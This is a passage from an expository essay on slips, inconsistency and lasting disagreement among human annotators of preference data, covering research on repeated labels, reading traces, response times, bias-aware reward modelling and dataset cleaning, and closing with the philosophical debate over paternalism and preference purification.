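| Moderate | 50, 70, 90 | 10, 30, 50 | 57 | 0.57 |
| Harsh | 80, 100, 100 | 40, 60, 80 | 82 | 0.50 |

Harsher annotators look more consistent here even though nobody has made a mistake. With one serious theme and two mild ones, the pattern reverses. The scale alone could therefore produce a negative correlation, but only with some mixes of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues don't report a test of this. Someone with the data could simulate annotators who differ only in harshness and see how much of the −0.65 correlation the simulation reproduces.

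Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing inconsistent annotators reverses the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests, but their appendix suggests a smaller effect. They repeatedly drew five annotators at random and took a majority vote, with 50 as the threshold for "harmful". Drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests, or 11%. Drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11 verdicts, and the 18.6% seems to come from adding the two results. Similarly, the 13 points are the gap between the two halves, and removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half as much.

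Li and colleagues had also favoured borderline requests, for which a small change in the average can easily change the verdict. The new verdict may be worse than the original. If the permissive annotators' scores reflected their real views, discarding those scores is overcorrection and raises a moral question about whose judgment should count. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether filtering improves a reward model.

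### Asking the same question again

Researchers can learn more by planning the repeats in advance. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 10 people chose which of two chatbot responses they would rather receive, and chose again three days later. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). When their first preference was slight, they stuck to it in 17 of 29 comparisons (59%), compared with 34 of the other 46 (74%). Close choices may well be less stable, but with so few comparisons this difference could be due to chance.

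Non-attitudes and slips could each explain the 68%. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose there are no ties. Perhaps people had firm preferences in 36% of the comparisons and chose at random in the other 64%, half of which would match by luck:

0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68

Or perhaps they had a preference every time but slipped on 20% of occasions. Their two answers would then match if they slipped neither time or both times:

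0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

A third round wouldn't help, because both explanations predict that people would give the same answer all three times in 52% of comparisons. After ten rounds, people would give the same answer every time in about 36% of comparisons with random choices, but in only about 11% with slips. However, people would remember their answers long before the tenth round, so a developer would need many different pairs that test the same preference, such as blunt and gentle feedback on different business plans.

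Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. They suggest 15–20 repeats per annotator, which is enough to catch extreme cases but not to measure an individual precisely. If an annotator's true self-agreement rate is 68%, the rate observed over 20 repeats could easily fall anywhere from 48%, which is no better than choosing at random, to 88%.

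People seem to judge the same item more consistently when the question is more definite. In *Developing Consistency Among Undergraduate Graders Scoring Open-Ended Statistics Tasks* (2024), an instructor and several undergraduates scored the same statistics answers twice, about ten weeks apart. The instructor's self-agreement was 0.82, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The 95% interval for the least consistent undergraduate was 0.46 to 0.68. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When they saw the same pairs again in the opposite order, their ratings changed by an average of only 0.21 to 0.33 points, depending on the kind of similarity.

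Changes in a person's labels may follow a pattern. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled the function of each, then repeated the task months later. The expert divided the myths in much the same places but gave the segments different labels. The sequence of labels was similar but started one step earlier or later. An annotator might likewise notice the same flaws in a response twice but describe or weigh them differently.

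*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) assesses annotators by whether they give the same labels when they label the same items twice. In its comparisons, this often worked better than checking labels against an expert's, especially when preferences were close to evenly split. It would also be fairer to the man who prefers blunt feedback, since his labels are consistent. But, like Steiner's test for competent preferences, it would miss stable biases.

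### Annotators as judges of their own reasons

Repeated labels can show that someone changed her answer, but not why. Some evidence of the reasons comes from the explanations that Weber-Genzel and colleagues collected for *VariErr NLI* and later asked the annotators to review.

One item gave the price of newspaper inserts as possibly "as low as 5 or 6 cents" each. Annotators had to decide whether this implied that an insert can cost as much as $5. One said it did and explained, "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper." Later, that annotator and all three others rejected the explanation. This looks like a slip, probably from reading cents as dollars.

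Another annotator said the text contradicted the statement because the text mentioned cents, not $5. This annotator later withdrew the explanation, although two of the other three accepted it. By then, all of them had read a colleague's point that the text gives only the lowest price, not the highest. The annotator may have noticed a careless mistake or learned from a better argument.

After the review, 129 of the 878 distinct labels (15%) were no longer supported by anyone who had given them. Removing these labels raised agreement between annotators from 0.35 to 0.50 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Errors therefore accounted for some of the disagreement, but much remained among labels that annotators still supported.

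When Weber-Genzel and colleagues kept only the explanations that at least two of the other three annotators accepted, agreement rose to 0.69. Some of this increase is automatic, since removing labels that other annotators reject leaves the ones they agree on. The filter also removes views that people still hold. Of 153 rejected explanations for the label "neutral", other annotators had rejected 92 that their writers still accepted.

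Weber-Genzel et al. also tested whether anyone could find the errors without asking the original annotator. They ranked the 878 labels by how suspicious they looked, using several methods. Of the 100 labels that the annotators' colleagues trusted least, 47 were errors. GPT-4, now an old model, found 46 in its top 100, and random selection would find about 15. Deleting the 100 labels that colleagues trusted least would therefore remove 53 valid ones. Most of these were on items with more than one valid label, where a developer would most want to preserve differences of opinion.

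### Differences that last

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, divide the error in a label into three parts:

label = true value + effect of the item + annotator's tendency + noise on the occasion

The item effect includes anything that makes an item ambiguous or difficult for everyone. An annotator's tendency might be a habit of scoring everything high, and the noise includes the effects of tiredness and distraction. Chew and colleagues applied their framework to the VariErr data and found evidence of all three.

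As with sentence ratings, repeated judgments can help separate noise from lasting differences between people. Separating an item's true value from its misleading effect is much harder, because both are the same for every annotator. In this model, slips caused by tiredness are noise, but slips that most people make, such as rejecting the rat sentence, are part of the item's misleading effect.

The model also has to specify whether all annotators share one true value. If they do, it counts the man's preference for blunt feedback as a tendency towards error. Chew and colleagues offer a second version in which each annotator can have their own true value, and a way to check which version fits a task better.

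There is good evidence that some differences between annotators persist. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, trained a program to predict which of the four VariErr annotators had produced a given label and explanation. They tested it on items not used in training, after removing as much of each item's subject matter as they could. Its accuracy was 57.3%, compared with 25% for random guessing, and rose to 96.4% when it was given the average of 50 labels and explanations from the same person.

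The annotators used the labels in different proportions. One chose "neutral" most often, and another chose "contradiction". But the program could also use their writing habits, such as the length of their explanations. These habits are weak evidence of an annotator's standards, and ordinary preference labels come without explanations. Four annotators are also too few to show how common such differences are.

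Li and colleagues found lasting differences in harm ratings too. Models predicted a person's ratings better when adapted to that person, which wouldn't have happened if people disagreed only because of momentary slips. Personal traits were much less informative. People with more experience of online abuse tended to give higher harm ratings, and more educated, male or liberal annotators tended to give lower ones, but these traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% in combination.

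A developer looking for performance errors should compare a label with the same annotator's other labels as well as with everyone else's. A preference for blunt feedback may be unusual in the group but normal for an annotator who always chooses it. If he suddenly chose the gentlest response available, that label would be worth checking, even though it matched the majority. Comparing his labels with each other can't identify errors that he makes every time.

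### What annotators read

Labels record only the final choice, but a developer can also record how someone reached it. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) recruited 300 people to judge which of two chatbot responses was more helpful. Three people judged each of 1,000 pairs. The text was blurred, so people had to move the mouse over words to read them. The dataset, PreferRead, records which words people uncovered, for how long and in what order.

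Agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25. People reread something in 54% of trials, most often the response they chose. On average, they skipped about 22 words of the response they rejected and 16 of the one they chose. Some of these were words like "a" and "the", which readers often pass over quickly. But skipping became more common towards the ends of responses, so many people seem to have decided before they finished reading.

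Annotators who reread something were more likely to agree with others. Those who went back and forth between the two responses were less likely to agree, as were those who moved between sections more often or read more slowly. These differences were small. Annotators who disagreed moved between sections 2.56 times on average, compared with 2.42 for those who agreed, and spent about 7% longer on each word. The share of words they read made no clear difference.

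The pairs themselves could produce this pattern, even if rereading does not prevent slips and hesitation is not a sign of them. If one response is clearly better, people may glance back at it to confirm their choice, and they will usually agree. If the responses are close, people may go back and forth and end up disagreeing without anyone having slipped. To separate these explanations, de Langis and colleagues would have needed to make some people reread and others not, using the same pairs.

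Agreement is also a poor measure of whether people are right. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) draws on Klaus Krippendorff's distinction between stability, reproducibility and accuracy. Labels are stable if the same person gives them again, reproducible if other people give them too, and accurate if they match some standard. Labels can be stable and reproducible but still wrong. If 90 out of 100 annotators miss an error in a recipe and choose that recipe, two annotators picked at random will agree 82% of the time. An annotator who rereads the recipe and finds the error will disagree with about 90% of her colleagues, so a developer who treated agreement as quality would trust her less than the annotators who missed it.

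Reading records are more useful for checking whether someone saw a particular detail. Suppose the wrong quantity is in the last line of the faulty recipe, and the annotator never uncovered that line. She can't have noticed the error and forgiven it. If she has also said she wants recipes to be accurate, her choice was very probably a slip. But if she uncovered the line, the record can't show whether she checked the arithmetic. The method also changes how people read, since some participants complained that moving the mouse slowed them down. An annotator who can see the whole page may skip more of it, or may spot a strange number at the bottom before reading anything else.

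## Reward-learning tests: what happens when suspected errors are discounted

A developer can remove labels that look like slips, give them less weight or reverse them. The best choice depends on how often her suspicions are right and whether the errors are all biased in the same direction.

### Random slips and one-sided slips

Suppose 90% of annotators really prefer response A to response B, but 20% of all labels come out the wrong way round by chance. The share of labels favouring A is then

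0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

The log-odds fall from 2.20 to 1.05, so with β at 1 a Bradley–Terry model puts the responses about half as far apart as it should. Stronger preferences suffer more. A 60% preference appears as 56%, but a unanimous one appears as 80%, so comparing two responses directly can never show a gap of more than 1.39, however terrible one of them is. At least the order survives, as long as fewer than half of the labels flip. A developer who knows the flip rate, e, can also undo the damage:

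true share = (observed share − e) / (1 − 2e) = (0.74 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.9

For the recipes, where only 40% of annotators chose the correct one, the same correction lowers that figure to 33%, which is further from the truth. The formula assumes that errors affect both responses equally, so it always enlarges the majority, even when the majority is wrong, as it was here.

Removing or reversing mistaken labels requires some way of detecting slips. In the first example, 20 of the 100 labels are slips. Suppose a detector flags 16 of them, along with 8 of the 80 good labels. Removing every flagged label leaves 4 slips among 76 labels, and A's share rises to 86%. Reversing the flagged labels fixes 16 errors but creates 8 new ones, and A's share rises only to 80%. If the detector had flagged 20 good labels instead of 8, reversing would have increased the number of errors from 20 to 24. Reversing reduces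 errors only if more than half of the flagged labels are slips. Removing flagged labels, or partly removing them by giving them less weight, can work with a less accurate detector, because it lowers the error rate whenever slips are more common among the flagged labels than among the rest.

A lower error count can still hide overcorrection. Suppose the developer flags every label that disagrees with the majority. This flags 26 labels, of which 18 are slips and 8 are sincere votes for B. Because most are slips, she reverses them all, and the number of errors falls from 20 to 10. But all 100 labels now favour A, so the data no longer show that 10% of annotators prefer B.

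### Modelling the mistake

A developer can avoid judging labels one by one if she knows what kinds of errors people make. Most early work on this idea concerned inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers a reward function from what someone does. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) inferred preferences while allowing for false beliefs and for impatience that makes people act against their own plans.

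Suppose eating cake late at night is worth 6 to a woman, and the good sleep she would lose by eating it is worth 10 but comes an hour later. In one standard model of impatience, she divides each value by one plus the delay in hours. An hour beforehand, the cake is worth 3 to her and the sleep 3.3, so she plans to skip the cake. When the cake is in front of her, it is worth 6 and the sleep only 5, so she eats it. A program that assumes she is rational will conclude that she prefers the cake, but one with the right model of impatience can work out that she values the sleep more, especially if it also has data on her plans.

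Someone has to specify which bias that program should look for. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried to learn the bias itself from behaviour across similar tasks. They concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge, and their method did only slightly better than assuming that people are rational apart from random noise. They attributed the weak result to their neural network's imprecise planning. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that behaviour alone can't separate biases from rewards suggests that a better network wouldn't have been enough.

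In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) asked how much a correct model of people's biases would help in inferring what they want. They simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, including impatience, optimism and random noise, in small artificial environments. For seven of the eight, at least one level of the bias allowed better inference than perfectly rational behavior did.

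Irrational behaviour can be more informative than rational behaviour because it varies more with what the person wants. In one simulation by Chan and colleagues, a far-sighted driver merges into a lane in much the same way however much she cares about speed. A short-sighted driver swerves off the road to overtake if she cares enough about speed, and merges normally otherwise. By the researchers' figures, watching the short-sighted driver removed about half of the uncertainty over which of four possible rewards she had, while watching the far-sighted driver removed less than 1%. Similarly, annotators who never made mistakes would always pick the better response, however small or large the difference, so their labels would reveal only the order. Random slips also reveal the size of the difference, because they become rarer as it grows.

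The benefit of discounting suspected errors depends on having the right model of those errors. When Chan and colleagues treated biased people as rational but noisy, as the Bradley–Terry model does, inference was sometimes worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the initial guess. Modelling the right kind of bias with the wrong strength was often good enough. They used simulated people because nobody can check what real people's rewards are, so the results can't show which biases real annotators have.

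Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give an example closer to the faulty recipe. A shopper buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging because she doesn't notice a cheaper, bigger bag beside it. A robot that assumes she considered both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. In the worst cases they studied, the robot's estimate moves towards the opposite of the person's true reward.

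No model of a person will be perfect, so it matters how much harm small errors do. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) consider people choosing from a continuous range of actions. They prove that, for any set of observed actions, they can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but whose reward the program infers with a squared error more than half the largest possible. The construction places the person's biases on precisely the actions that appear in the data, which the researchers think is unlikely in practice.

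Their second result is more hopeful. Under an extra condition,

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average error in the model of the person

The bound measures the error in the model by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Halving the divergence halves the bound. The bound holds when the logarithm of the probability of any choice, plotted against the reward, curves downwards everywhere, and c is the minimum curvature.

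Hong and colleagues find that many natural biases meet this condition, but the simple random flips described earlier don't. With a flip rate of 20%, the chance of choosing a response never falls below 20%, so the curve levels off for very bad responses. It bends in a way that violates the condition once more than two-thirds of people really prefer the other response. The developer can still correct for flips if she knows their rate, but if she ignores them, this guarantee doesn't apply.

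Annotators may also become better judges with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies someone who is still discovering what she likes, such as a film viewer trying different genres. If we assume only that her average loss from choosing badly approaches zero over time, a program can find her best option by copying her latest choice, but no program can reliably recover how much she values the other options. A reward model needs those values too, so giving more weight to later labels would solve only part of the problem.

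### What a fast answer means

Response times could supply some of the information that choices lack, because people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) showed that response times can reveal which option people prefer without the usual assumptions about how the noise in their choices is distributed.

The drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use to describe quick decisions, makes the connection precise. In the version that *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses, a running total of evidence starts at zero. It drifts towards the better response at a speed equal to the difference in reward, v, with random wobbles along the way. The person chooses when the total reaches ½ in either direction. It follows that

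P(choosing the better response) = 1 / (1 + e^(−v))

average time = tanh(v/2) / (2v)

The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1. These values show what the second adds. The times are scaled so that a 50/50 choice takes ten seconds.

| Difference in reward | Choose the better response | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10.0 seconds |
| 1 | 73% | 9.2 seconds |
| 2.2 | 90% | 7.3 seconds |
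| 5 | 99.3% | 3.9 seconds |
| 10 | 99.995% | 2.0 seconds |

A developer would need hundreds of labels to distinguish the last two rows by choices alone, but the average response time falls by half between them. This agrees with *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024), which reports that response times add information about preference strength when preferences are strong. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) presents a training method where small errors in the model of response times don't bias the rewards. *In-Context Reward Adaptation* proves that a model can't adapt to every new type of annotator from labels alone, and shows that response times remove this limitation if people behave as the drift-diffusion model predicts.

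Real response times also depend on how fast people read and how long the responses are. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares times only within groups of similar labels, such as those from one annotator, and uses only their order. If Ann chose faster on one pair of responses than on another, training pushes the reward model towards a larger score gap for the first pair. With simulated response times, this method needed only 61–83% as many labels to match an ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

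Using response times to estimate preference strength didn't work with real times from MultiPref, a dataset of labels from 227 crowdworkers. Kaufmann and colleagues suspect the times were uninformative because annotators also had to rate the strength of each preference and justify it. Agreement among the four annotators who judged each pair was a better guide to strength. Using it raised the reward model's score on RewardBench 2, a standard test for reward models, by 3.0 percentage points. Using annotators' own ratings of whether a preference was slight or clear raised the score by only 0.6 points, which could be chance.

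Even good response times wouldn't identify slips. An annotator who picks the warm recipe after two seconds may love warm prose, or she may not have checked the arithmetic. The drift-diffusion model treats a fast choice only as a sign of strong preference, so a developer who used it would put the faulty recipe even further ahead. Someone looking for careless answers would instead distrust the label because it was fast. Slow answers are ambiguous too, since people take longer both when the responses are close and when they check carefully. Agreement among annotators doesn't rule out slips either, because all four may have missed the same error.

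### Lowering β for suspicious choices

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, look for slips directly. They ask a language model how likely it is that a cognitive bias influenced each choice, and lower β for the suspicious ones:

β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − D)))

D is the estimated probability of bias, θ is the threshold at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. In the larger experiment, k was 30 and θ was 0.40, so a label with D at 0.3 gets a β of 0.95, and one with D at 0.5 gets 0.05. With such a steep curve, the method comes close to keeping some labels and removing others.

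Horter and colleagues tested it on questions designed to trigger biases, reducing each question to a correct answer and a biased one. A well-known example describes Linda, a former philosophy student who cares about discrimination, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Many people choose the second, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. The BRU dataset has 205 such questions covering eight biases, and the CogBias dataset has about 29,000 covering 29.

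Horter and colleagues simulated the annotators' labels, usually with three votes for the biased answer to every one for the correct answer. They trained a reward model on these labels, used it to fine-tune a language model, and measured how often the language model answered new questions correctly.

| Test | Biased to correct labels | Before fine-tuning | Fixed β of 1 | Adjusted β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
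| CogBias | 1 to 1 | 42.4% | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| CogBias | 3 to 1 | 42.4% | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| CogBias | 5 to 1 | 42.4% | 1.8% | 53.5% |
| BRU | 3 to 1 | about 41% | 9.9% | 49.2% |

The BRU test had only 21 questions, so the improvement from 41% to 49% could be due to chance. The other gains are large. Fixed values of β between 0.1 and 1 all failed, as expected, because no single positive β can overturn a majority. When three biased labels oppose one correct label, the correct answer wins only if each biased label's β is less than a third of the correct label's.

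Horter and colleagues also tried lowering β for trickier questions, regardless of which answer the label favoured. Accuracy on BRU was 9.4%, no better than with a fixed β. Likewise, a developer who gave less weight to every label from the end of a shift still wouldn't get the correct recipe ranked higher if only tired annotators had judged it. She would need to know which of their choices were mistakes.

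The method therefore depends heavily on the language model that estimates D. For CogBias, this was Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, which identified the biased answer in 82.2% of pairs. Compared with using a fixed β, the fine-tuned model's accuracy rose by more than 80 points on the 21 biases where Mistral was right over 85% of the time, but by at most one point on the four where Mistral was right less than 55% of the time. Horter and colleagues had also checked Mistral against 20 examples of each bias with known answers, and reversed its scores for biases where it was usually wrong.

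On these questions, spotting the biased answer amounts to knowing the right one, so a developer could probably have got similar results by discarding the simulated votes and training on the judge's answers. Horter and colleagues don't report that comparison. The experiment shows that a competent judge can protect a reward model from one-sided errors, which is useful when the errors are things like wrong quantities in recipes. But every question had a right answer, so the experiment doesn't test what happens to contested values. A judge could do well on all of these questions and still attribute the man's preference for blunt feedback to a bias towards negativity.

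### Filtering real datasets

In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) tested 13 cleaning methods on four widely used preference datasets, with labels from both people and language models. They trained one language model on the original data and another on the cleaned data, then compared the answers. Their first measure was the average score that a separate reward model gave to each model's answers. These are the results for two ways of detecting bad labels: a majority vote of six reward models, and the judgment of GPT-4o, now an old model.

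| Dataset | No cleaning | Vote, removed | Vote, reversed | GPT-4o, removed | GPT-4o, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 | 6.11 | 5.77 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 | 4.19 | 3.99 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 | 6.93 | 5.75 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 | 5.66 | 5.30 |

Yeh and Li tested five ways of detecting bad labels on four datasets, and for each of the 20 combinations they tried both removing and reversing the flagged labels. Removing them worked better than leaving the data alone in 13 combinations, while reversing them did so in only 3.

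They looked at 50 flagged items from HelpSteer2 to find out why. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question or a request to describe products without any information about them. Some of the flagged labels were correct. Removing an arbitrary label on a greeting does little harm, but reversing it doesn't help.

However, better scores don't show that the removed labels were slips. One of the 13 methods doesn't use the labels and simply keeps the 6,000 most complex prompts. It beat the uncleaned data on three of the four datasets, although the difference on HelpSteer2 was tiny. Cleaning can evidently help by improving the mix of prompts, even when it doesn't identify mistaken judgments.

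The measure also favours common preferences. Reward models learn from preference labels, so they are likely to share some tendencies. If six of them vote on which labels to remove and a seventh scores the result, the score may rise partly because the filtered data match those shared tendencies. The vote could easily remove the man's labels, and the score would not fall to reflect his loss.

Yeh and Li's second measure was how often GPT-4o judged answers from a model trained on the cleaned data to be at least as good as the answers they were compared with, using 200 prompts per dataset. Ties count as successes, so two equally good models would score above 50%, and a score of 65% isn't necessarily an improvement. GPT-4o agreed strongly with human judgments on 50 items, but this check also concerned which answer was better, not which labels were wrong. Yeh and Li acknowledge that without verified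 labels they can't measure how many errors a method misses or how many good labels it discards.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, had more success with reversing labels. They used human checks, language models and reward models to select 26 million of 40 million preference pairs. A reward model trained on the selected pairs averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks. When they added pairs from the discarded 14 million with the labels reversed, the average rose to 88.6.

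The two results are compatible. Liu and colleagues reversed only pairs where their checks favoured the rejected response, so more than half of the reversals may well have been right. The studies also measured different things, as Liu and colleagues' benchmarks test whether a reward model picks the designated better response, while Yeh and Li tested the answers of a language model trained on the cleaned data.

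The most useful part of Liu and colleagues' work concerns how people checked the labels. They compared three procedures, starting from a reward model with an average score of 71.0:

| What the human checkers had | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and guidelines for judging it | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, language models and a strict procedure | 74.2 | 3.2 |

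The checkers worked on different pairs under each procedure, and Liu and colleagues had found differences of up to 0.6 points between the sets of pairs beforehand. These differences may therefore account for the gain of 0.4, but they are too small to explain the gain of 3.2. In a separate comparison, filtering by language models alone raised the score by just 0.1.

If slips had been the main problem, a careful second reading should have fixed many of them. The much larger gain from using search engines and running code suggests that many of the bad labels came from ignorance, or from errors that nobody can find just by reading. But the guidelines listed the qualities checkers should look for in a good response, so some of the improvement may come from applying the designers' standards more consistently. That is fine for code that has to run, but for feedback on a business plan it could override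 the annotator's own standard.

To measure how much a filter overcorrects, researchers would need unusual labels that annotators had reconsidered and reaffirmed. They could then report the share of these that the filter discards, separately from its overall accuracy. None of these studies does this. Ghafouri and colleagues leave the same gap, since their filtering of harm ratings changed the verdicts but they didn't show which were right.

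### Learning the reason behind a choice

A model can also learn the wrong thing from labels that contain no errors. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who always picks doctors who take time to explain the options. By coincidence, these doctors are all family doctors. An assistant could learn that she wants family doctors when she actually wants explanations.

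Ashkinaze and colleagues tested which kind of lesson models draw by showing them a user's past choices between AI assistants. In every example, a value was paired with a surface feature. For instance, the user might always choose an assistant that avoids harm and uses formal language over one that puts justice first and uses informal language. The model then had to predict the user's choice after the surface features were swapped, so that the assistant that avoids harm now used informal language.

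Across nine models from 2024 and 2025, predictions followed the value only 30% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Increasing the number of examples from a handful to 40 made almost no difference, and larger models did slightly worse. Telling the models to follow the deeper value raised the figure to 33%, and asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%.

These predictions weren't necessarily mistakes, since the examples supported both explanations equally and some people do care about formal language. Ashkinaze and colleagues checked that people could match each option to its value, but didn't ask them to make the same predictions from examples alone, so it is unclear how much better a person would do. The models also learned from examples in a prompt, and a reward model trained on many thousands of labels might behave differently. Still, results this far below chance suggest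 that models tend to rely on surface features when the data support both explanations equally.

The same thing could happen with the man who prefers blunt feedback. Blunt responses tend to be short, so a reward model could fit all his labels by favouring short responses. Cleaning wouldn't help, because none of his labels is wrong. The developer would have to show him new pairs that separate the two features, such as a long, blunt response and a short, gentle one.

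## Paternalism: arguments and evidence on overriding people's judgments

Paternalism means restricting a person's choices for her own good, and philosophers and economists have long argued about when it is justified. A developer who discounts an annotator's label also overrules her, but the case is slightly different because she gets the same pay either way and doesn't have to use the response she rated. If the developer has misread her, the users who share her values are worse off. But as with paternalism, the developer has to claim to know what another person really wants.

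### Means and ends

If a woman who wants to visit Leeds boards the London train, a guard who tells her she is on the wrong train corrects her means. If he knows where she wants to go but says nothing because London has better museums, he replaces her end with his own. Discounting the tired annotator's label likewise corrects her means if she wanted the right quantities and failed to check them, whereas discounting the man's preference for blunt feedback replaces his end with someone else's.

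A slip is a judgment that departs from the person's own standard, so discounting a real slip corrects only the person's means. But the developer has to infer that standard, and if she gets it wrong, discounting the judgment overrides one of the person's ends, even if she means well.

The same label can also reflect either kind of reason. An annotator may prefer gentle feedback because she thinks people learn more from it. If they don't, she has chosen a poor way to reach her goal, and evidence might change her mind. Another annotator may choose the same response because she values kindness for its own sake, so evidence about learning would not give her a reason to change her choice.

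### The case for discounting

People who favour correcting choices say that doing so respects the chooser. In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein aim to make people better off "as judged by themselves". Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, explain that this approach takes a person's real preferences to be the ones she would act on with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Inferring these from her actual, imperfect choices is called preference purification. On this view, a developer who trains a chatbot on the tired annotator's label shows her no respect, because with full attention she would want the other recipe.

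Infante and colleagues describe a medical version of the idea, which Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker proposed. A doctor has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once answered a survey about hypothetical treatments. Her answers conflict in ways that fit known biases, such as giving losses too much weight. The doctor estimates and removes the effects of these biases, then picks the treatment that the corrected answers favour. Asking the patient to reconsider would be better, but she can't answer. A developer working with old labels may be in the same position if the annotators are no longer available.

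The doctor's correction assumes that the patient would want to follow expected utility theory. The gambling experiments showed that many people knowingly reject parts of that theory, so the doctor could be overriding a genuine preference.

Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a more cautious rule. Roughly, one option is better for a person than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available. If she sometimes chooses each, the rule does not rank them. An analyst may disregard a choice only with evidence that the person misunderstood her options, for example because her attention or memory failed. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look the wrong way and step into traffic. These visitors plainly hadn't noticed the car, so nobody concludes that they wanted to be hit.

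Suppose an annotator picks the correct recipe in the morning and the faulty one in the evening. By this rule, the developer can't yet rank the two. If a reading record shows that the annotator never uncovered the line with the wrong quantity in the evening, the developer can set that choice aside and rank the correct recipe higher. Tiredness alone is weaker evidence, so the developer could provisionally treat the evening choice as suspect and check whether any conclusions depend on it. The developer would have no grounds for setting aside any of the man's choices.

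Bernheim and Rangel also warn against simply following whatever a person chooses most often, because she may see her options clearly only in unusual conditions. If an annotator hurries through nineteen recipes and reads the twentieth carefully, her judgment of the twentieth may reveal more about her standards than her other judgments do.

### The inner rational agent

Infante and colleagues think that preference purification rests on a mistaken picture of people. They describe an experiment in which students who had just been given a coffee mug typically wanted $7.12 to give it up. Other students, who could choose between a mug and money, valued the mug at $3.12. Owning a mug for a few minutes seems a poor reason to value it at more than twice as much, so something has gone wrong, but the experiment doesn't show which price is the mistake.

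To get an answer, purifiers must assume that each student has a consistent underlying valuation. Infante and colleagues call the holder of these hidden preferences the inner rational agent, a perfect reasoner trapped inside a shell of faulty human psychology. They object that nobody has explained how this agent would form its preferences.

They illustrate the problem with a man called Joe, who chooses cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner is like Joe, except that he has unlimited attention, knowledge, reasoning power and self-control. He knows what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. But there may be no formula for weighing health against enjoyment. If his reasons don't settle the choice, he makes no mistake by taking whichever dessert is at the front, just as Joe does. He could invent a fixed ranking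 to be consistent, but we would learn nothing from it about what Joe wants.

An annotator who values both kindness and frankness could be in the same position. She may pick whichever feedback she reads first, even when she is fully alert. In that case, there is no label she would have given without the error.

Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are clear mistakes. When energy companies sell the same product at different prices, customers who pick a more expensive tariff have presumably made a mistake, because they would rather pay less. Preferring a recipe with wrong quantities is similar, but preferring a certain tone of feedback is more like choosing a dessert. Infante and colleagues' objection is therefore much stronger against "correcting" labels about tone than against discounting labels that overlook an arithmetic error.

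Thoma (2020) mentions humility about other people's interests as another reason for taking choices at face value. An outsider who finds a choice odd may just not know what the person cares about.

One of several replies from purifiers comes from the philosopher Daniel Hausman, a main target of the critique. He treats preferences as evidence about well-being and doesn't think well-being consists of satisfying them, so purified preferences only need to be better evidence than the raw ones. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, acknowledge that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they attacked.

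A later paper, *The econ within or the econ above*, separates procedural rationality (roughly, how well a person reasons) from structural rationality (roughly, whether her attitudes fit together). A purifier who relies on structural rationality can look for a coherent version of someone's preferences without assuming there is a perfect reasoner inside her. This is a good answer to the complaint about psychology, but coherence alone doesn't determine which preference to revise, since a student could become consistent by adopting either price for the mug.

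Bernheim and Rangel's rule handles such cases better because it can leave options unranked. A developer could likewise record that an annotator has no clear preference about tone, instead of filling in the one she supposedly would have had.

### Standards instead of preferences

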